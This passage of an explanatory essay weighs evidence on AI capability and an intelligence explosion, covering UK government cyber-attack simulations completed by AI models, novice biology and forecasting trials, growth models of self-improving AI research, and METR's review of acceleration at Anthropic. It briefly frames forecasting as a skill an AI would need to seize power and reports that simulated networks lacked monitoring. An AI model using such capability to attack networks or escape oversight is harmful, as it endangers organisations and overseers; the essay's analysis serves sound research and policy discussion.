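The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. The institute notes that real attacks of this kind link dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts hours, days or weeks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the whole simulation.

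| Model | When the result appeared | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Late April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The earlier figures come from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the later ones from the UK AI Security Institute. Each result comes from only ten attempts, so the difference between 2 and 3 means nothing, and part of the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so a few weeks earlier, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

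When a task has many steps, a small gain in skill at each one can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose that each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, so that the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^32. A success rate of 3 in 10 requires *p* to be about 96.3%, and a rate of 6 in 10 requires about 98.4%. Improving each step by roughly two percentage points would therefore double the number of complete attacks. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a model can often retry a step that failed. Still, it suggests why a system can look harmless on a long task until shortly before it succeeds.

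The simulation was easier to attack than a well-defended network. The Decoder notes that nobody was defending or monitoring it, and that models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute reported how often models finished, but not how they compared with human experts on the same network, so the results don't measure an advantage over people. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence about attacks on real companies, but one incident can't show how often they would succeed.

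### Laboratory biology

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. If beginners lacked only answers of that quality, access to the model should have helped them a great deal in a laboratory.

Access to AI made no clear difference to novices' performance in the one large randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual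 safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the other procedures before failing. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have made success slightly less likely or considerably more likely.

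Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This would make sense if much of the difficulty lay in knowledge that people pass on by demonstration. The models also made mistakes that novices could not spot, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences.

The trial is weaker evidence against a large effect than it appears from its headline figures. Few people in either group finished, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the group without AI to finish. They overestimated how well novices would do without AI and, by a much larger margin, how much AI would help.

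The models also date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the trial with a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested beginners, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same models because she would notice their errors. Neither study tested what an AI could do if it controlled laboratory robots or hired experienced staff.

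### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answers yet, so they cannot be in a model's training data. The website Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. Entrants give probabilities and score more points the closer their forecasts are to what happens.

AI systems were clearly worse than good human forecasters until recently. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both, the best AI finished 25th in the June 2025 results and eighth of 549 in the next round, according to a press report quoted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025). Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

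Metaculus then compared ten of these professionals with a team of the best AI forecasters on 99 questions from early 2026. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the humans' lead could have been chance. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI in the 2026 comparison.

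In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. He thinks the AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

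In these results, AI roughly matches good human forecasters, and there are signs that it is ahead. It isn't clear how much more it can improve. If the best humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will soon stop improving. Otherwise, it may pass through the range of human ability as quickly as it did in Go.

A system planning to seize power would also need to predict what would happen if it took a particular step, and compare that with the alternatives. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers there think AI has improved since but is still behind the best humans.

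### What the comparisons support

The advantage is largest in chess, where the rules never change and a developer can test an improvement over thousands of games. It is smallest, or at least hardest to detect, in laboratory work. Hacking is closer to chess, because it is quickly clear whether a step has worked. This pattern fits Amodei's suggestion that the value of extra intelligence varies greatly from task to task. But tasks with results that are quick to score are also easier for researchers to study and for developers to train AI on. There might still be an unmeasured advantage in government offices or factories.

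Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. Leela does worse in handicap games when its human opponents have hours to think, the persuasive AI lost its lead when it had to write slowly, and AI forecasters benefit from faster research. In the hacking test, models got further when they could use more computation. This looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence. Chess without a handicap is an exception, because even the best humans lose when given extra time.

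These results partly support the critics. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence would win, but odds chess shows that such a prediction also depends on the starting position. A strong player with an extra rook and enough time can beat a program that plays far better than any human. In persuasion, the AI had a useful lead over experts but gained no control over the people it talked to. In virology, AI systems gave excellent answers to written questions but did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

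The results count against the critics' view that humans are already close to the best possible performance. Current AI systems were more persuasive in text than world-champion debaters, who had trained for years at winning arguments. The results also count against the idea that people are safe as long as they start with more resources, since Nakamura lost despite starting with an extra rook.

None of these experiments involved a mind far above present systems in every field, and no experiment can until someone builds one. The language models were better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and Leela is far above people only at chess.

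Odds chess gives a reason not to treat today's margins as fixed. An earlier chess program, Komodo Dragon, was already much stronger than any human. Yet Marcogio9 (2024), writing for the Leela project, records that Komodo Dragon won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters who had an extra knight. Leela later beat Nakamura 14–2 while giving the same handicap. The comparison isn't exact, because the time limits may have differed and Leela's developers had trained it specifically for such games. But the handicap that programs could overcome kept growing after they had surpassed the best humans. Assuming that this growth will continue without limit would be just as risky, because no improvement in play will let a lone king beat a full set of pieces.

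## How could gains in capability compound?

The case for rapid compounding is that AI systems could do their developers' jobs, so each improvement would also make the next one easier to produce. The chess program Leela plays far better than its developers but cannot do their jobs, and chess programs improved because people kept working on them. Feedback in which improvements help produce further improvements is common and usually harmless. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design chips. The dispute is over whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough to outweigh whatever slows progress.

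### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's idea as a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
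2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each premise has an exception for events that would prevent it, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still reject a takeoff that lasts months.

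The third premise describes compounding. Chalmers supports it by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the thirty-first is more than 17 times as good as the first. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns of this kind could defeat his argument.

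In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence about the returns to improving intelligence. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference within several million years, without any foresight. He argued that the improvement should have stalled if better brains had quickly become much harder to find.

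Human evolution is some evidence that the returns to better brain designs did not fall sharply just above the level of an ape. But natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, so human evolution is not an example of the loop Yudkowsky wanted to understand. Henrich's work on culture also suggests that bigger brains account for only part of what separates people from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open problem.

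### The standard growth model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress. (The research bottlenecks discussed earlier come from a different economist, Benjamin Jones.) Applied to AI, the equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.

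The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way and sometimes make the same discovery, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If β is 0.25 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* halves by the time *A* has risen 16-fold.

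With a fixed number of human researchers, then, growth slows down. But suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is now the compute available to run AI researchers, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so that *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With compute fixed, δC^λ is a constant, *k*, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r, where

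r = 1 + λ − β.

This exponent is the returns parameter, *r*. Growth speeds up if *r* is greater than 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the company has twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

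Suppose that *k* = 1, *A* starts at 1, and λ is 0.5. Only β differs between the columns of the table.

| Year | r = 0.75 (β = 0.75) | r = 1 (β = 0.5) | r = 1.25 (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | Infinite |

In the last column, *A* = (1 − t/4)^(−4), which grows without limit as *t* approaches four years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and it appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote, a line the curve approaches but never crosses. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field believes *A* would become infinite. Proponents claim only that the equation could fit for part of that period, and a 256-fold improvement in three years would be extraordinary even if growth stopped there.

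The first year is just as important for the dispute because the three columns are still close together at its end, at 2.4, 2.7 and 3.2, although one leads to slow growth and another to explosive growth. An observer with rough measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats feedback as continuous, as though every tiny improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a better AI system can't help with research until somebody has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls this delay the generation time and argues that most models understate its importance.

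Suppose each round of improvement takes a full year. With *r* = 1.25 and the same starting point, the rule becomes

A(next year) = A + A^1.25.

*A* reaches 2, 4.4, 10.7 and about 30 at the ends of the first four years. The continuous equation gave infinity at the end of year four. If each round took six months and added half as much, *A* would reach about 106 by then.

Growth in the yearly version still speeds up. *A* doubles in the first year, nearly triples in the fourth and rises almost eightfold in the eighth, when it passes 18,000. It eventually overtakes any exponential, but it is finite on every date because a finite number of rounds have each added a finite amount. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote. Ord gives a simpler example, in which capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, it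 would never lead to a singularity, though many people would take it for the start of one.

He then proves that a singularity is possible only if the times taken by all future rounds add up to a finite total and the gains from those rounds add up without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain per round. If the rounds do shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

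Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between one generation of AI and the next can approach zero. Some improvements to AI take decades, such as replacing the current technology for printing chips. A better way of training models may take months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of the system, and there would soon be little left in it to improve.

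He suggests that an intelligence explosion might therefore go through four phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, each round gets shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The third phase could still be very fast. If each round doubled *A*, the first four rounds might take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and later rounds a month each, the shortest time possible. *A* would then rise 16-fold in almost two years and another 4,096-fold in the following year, even though growth would by then be only exponential. Ord's theorem rules out something that few people expected, but it leaves open whether progress would be too fast for governments to follow. He notes that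 if AI made research ten times as fast, and never faster, it would still produce a decade's progress every year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a separate model, also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit once research is moving quickly. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, explains why the cycle might be hard to shorten. In his simulations, an agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent picks promising hypotheses more often, but each test takes just as long. An agent that picks well 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, however difficult the search is.

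Luuk's ceiling follows partly from how he defines intelligence. His agents can only choose tests from a list, whereas good scientists sometimes invent a quicker test or one that rules out fifty hypotheses at once. He also accepts that the ceiling mostly doesn't apply to purely digital work. Much AI research is digital, though large training runs are also slow experiments.

### Estimates of the returns to research

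Whether λ is greater than β is an empirical question. Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, because they can calculate it from two growth rates without choosing units for *A*. Many also call this ratio *r*, which is confusing, but the threshold is the same, since the ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1.

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The simplest way to estimate it, described in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), is to divide the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research inputs. If effort doubled and AI software became three times as efficient every year, the ratio would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

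The best-known estimates come from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Tadepalli lists the paper's range next to his own estimate and those of Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
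|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI software, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which supports the view that gains will compound. But most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, and the answer depends heavily on what researchers choose to measure.

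Tadepalli's figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. He estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio just above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Combined with Tadepalli's estimate of staff growth, those would give ratios of about 0.5 and 2.7.

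The growth rate of research effort is just as uncertain, because AI companies have been adding chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute counted for half of research effort and grew at that rate, Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, and the model would predict a slowdown.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, which seems right. The experts' estimates also all describe what human researchers achieved in the past, and AI researchers might duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do.

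Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising.

Other feedback loops could also strengthen a software loop. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the usual threshold assumes a constant amount of compute. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek models a wider network, in which better AI earns money to buy more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues explain that several loops can together sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. These economic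 loops are slower because they require new chip factories and power stations.

### When AI can do only some of the work

The substitution *L* = *CA* assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

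Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that depend on one another. For an explosion to happen, AI has to become capable of a larger share of the tasks and more efficient at the ones it can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one can't make up for a lack of progress on the other.

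He estimates that capability is improving more than fast enough and that efficiency is right at the threshold. When he ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, 49% of runs produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose and his model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. None of the runs in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

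There is no complete public list of the tasks in AI research, so for the capability estimate Tadepalli infers the automated share from time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This inference is questionable because a task can be short and still difficult. Deciding which of ten ideas deserves a month of computing time might take an experienced researcher an afternoon, and an AI that can write code for a week might still choose badly.

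Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a real acceleration could stall. Suppose that running a model involves two necessary processes that use equal compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the model would be only twice as efficient as before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop until someone improved the other process. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

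### The need for experiments

An AI researcher with a promising idea usually has to test it by training a model, which takes a lot of compute. If an AI company had a million artificial researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. This is probably the most important technical objection to a software-only explosion.

How much gains in capability compound depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments, for example by choosing better ones or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, experiments remain essential. For example, if labour and compute start out equally important and σ is 0.5, infinite labour would only double the effective amount of research, because the compute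 available for testing ideas would stay the same.

The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion occurs when λ is greater than β, as in the standard model. An explosion with σ below 1 requires β to be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find, and hardly anyone expects that.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have bought far more compute per researcher in response.

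In the first version of their model, Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes. The second version accounts for the enormous growth of leading models. Researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that would have been large enough to be useful in 2018, so Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. This gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thought would be useless without extra experiments.

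So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether we should count units of compute or large experiments. The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute that year went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. The sources may define the categories differently. Still, if nobody outside the companies knows the split for one company in one year, an estimate that depends on the split for four companies over a decade can't tell us much about which conclusion is right.

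The second version probably describes today's methods better, since researchers check important ideas at large scale. However, an AI workforce might discover how to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. We can't tell from past data whether it would, because that data comes from years when researchers were human and scarce.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough general case against the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

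Thorstad first argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating for long, so the claim that it will do so needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. One reply is that such growth has happened before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which produces the same kind of curve as *r* = 2. But the precedent also supports Thorstad's argument, because population growth peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since.

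Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find, as they have in chip design. The growth models already include this effect as β. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to compensate. We can't tell from the history of chips whether it will, because better chips did not directly create more chip designers. But Thorstad is right that defenders can't assume it will, as Good did when he wrote "unquestionably".

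He also argues that a process with many components can advance only as fast as the slowest one, and that hardware faces physical limits. Defenders can reply that a software explosion doesn't need new hardware, at least at first, and that the physical limits are far off. This reply is much stronger against the physical limits than against bottlenecks, because little is known about how much experimentation would be needed.

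Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in what computers achieve, for example in chess and weather forecasting. If intelligence behaves like this, the loop could produce ever more computation but only modest gains in ability. A partial answer is that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. The loop depends on how much a better AI speeds up AI research. A model could improve slowly on most tests and still become much more useful to researchers, or the reverse.

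Thorstad's objections are strong against the claim that an intelligence explosion is certain, or that it would continue until machines were unimaginably intelligent. They are weaker against the claim that AI might improve 20-fold in a year and then slow down. An early bottleneck could prevent that, but a distant physical limit or a gradual increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas would not.

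### More researchers or a better one

The growth models are much better evidence for compounding than for a godlike mind, because in most of them *A* measures efficiency. In the worked example with *r* = 1.25, *A* reaches 256 after three years, so the company can then run 256 times as many AI researchers on the same chips as it could at the start. This is what Ord calls a labour explosion, since none of the researchers needs to be cleverer than the first.

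Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation from industry trends. It multiplies 2.5-fold annual growth in the compute available for running models by a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, so the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On these figures, AI could transform science even without a self-sustaining loop, provided the trends continued until AI matched human researchers.

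Forethought considers the estimate conservative, because a company could use some of its gains to build more intelligent models instead of running more copies. In some fields, the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, even though their brains are not much bigger. Ord also sees the efficiency models as a lower bound, since AI developers would presumably choose the best mix of quantity and quality.

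It is reasonable to expect explosive growth in software efficiency to bring explosive growth in intelligence, but this assumes that intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) increases. Whitfill and Wu state this premise in a footnote. The growth equation doesn't contain it, and nobody has shown that it is true.

Past models give a rough idea of what the efficiency gains could achieve. Forethought estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense. If the 256-fold gain applied to training, it would cover less than half the distance between those two models on a logarithmic scale. That would be a major advance within three years, but it is hard to describe the result as a godlike mind. Another year of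 growth at the same or a higher rate could change that assessment, so the length of the explosion matters as much as its speed.

The gains might also be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow skills. AI could become superhuman at making training cheaper, where a program can check the results, while improving slowly at running a company or judging a person's motives. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not help current methods in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

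The self-improvement loop can also span several systems or companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several organisations that learn from one another's improvements. In this extended model, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's research is.

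## Do the measurements so far show compounding?

AI already speeds up AI research, and few people in this dispute deny it. Evidence that the gains compound would be a trend that keeps getting steeper by more than the growth in money, staff and chips can explain. A steady upward trend would not be enough, however steep it was.

### The two main yardsticks

No benchmark stays useful for long, because new models soon answer nearly everything on it correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by drawing on dozens of them. Its method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

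expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The constant α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 0.2, a model scores 50% on a benchmark that matches its capability and 88% on one that is 10 points easier. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150.

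METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, although the agent may need only minutes.

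On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The GPT-5 figure predates a correction that lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The horizon can therefore no longer show clearly whether progress is accelerating with the newest models.

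Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, uses a rule of thumb from Epoch that five more points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If the index rises by 15 points every year, its graph is a straight line, but by this rule the time horizon becomes about eight times as long each year.

Both yardsticks rely on tasks that are easy to score, and developers have strong reasons to train their models on similar tasks. The horizon also measures reliability as much as intelligence. Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

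2^(−t/h),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. In this model the horizon is proportional to what engineers call the mean time between failures. If the failure rate fell to zero, the horizon would become infinite, but the agent would not have become infinitely intelligent. A spreadsheet can already add up a column of numbers that would take an accountant a century.

In the model, an agent's horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. The real horizon may fall even faster at first, since METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about three hours.

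### The acceleration of 2024

Progress sped up in 2024, before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

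In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability over time. For three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upward fitted any single measure about as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

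A single speedup followed by steady progress suggests that people found a better method, whereas a self-amplifying loop should make progress keep speeding up. The public record since 2024 looks more like a single speedup. The best ECI score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, which is close to Epoch's estimate of about 15 points a year for the period after April 2024.

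Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that Anthropic might be starting a new acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it uses.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

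METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of efficiency gains, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Their main calculation used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

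Three unreleased Anthropic models are important to this result. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He also reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document it published with that model in September. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

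The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would overstate their models' abilities. A third possibility is that Anthropic has accelerated more than other companies.

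METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR reached this estimate partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic's training compute was growing no faster than before, which rules out the explanation that worried Todd. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR does not think they could explain why it has lasted.

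If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's staff told METR that the tools mostly assist human researchers, and this would be a large effect for tools of that kind.

Hardly anyone can check this evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of what METR considered most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, and its own team did not fully agree. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would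 show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and faster progress would appeal to investors.

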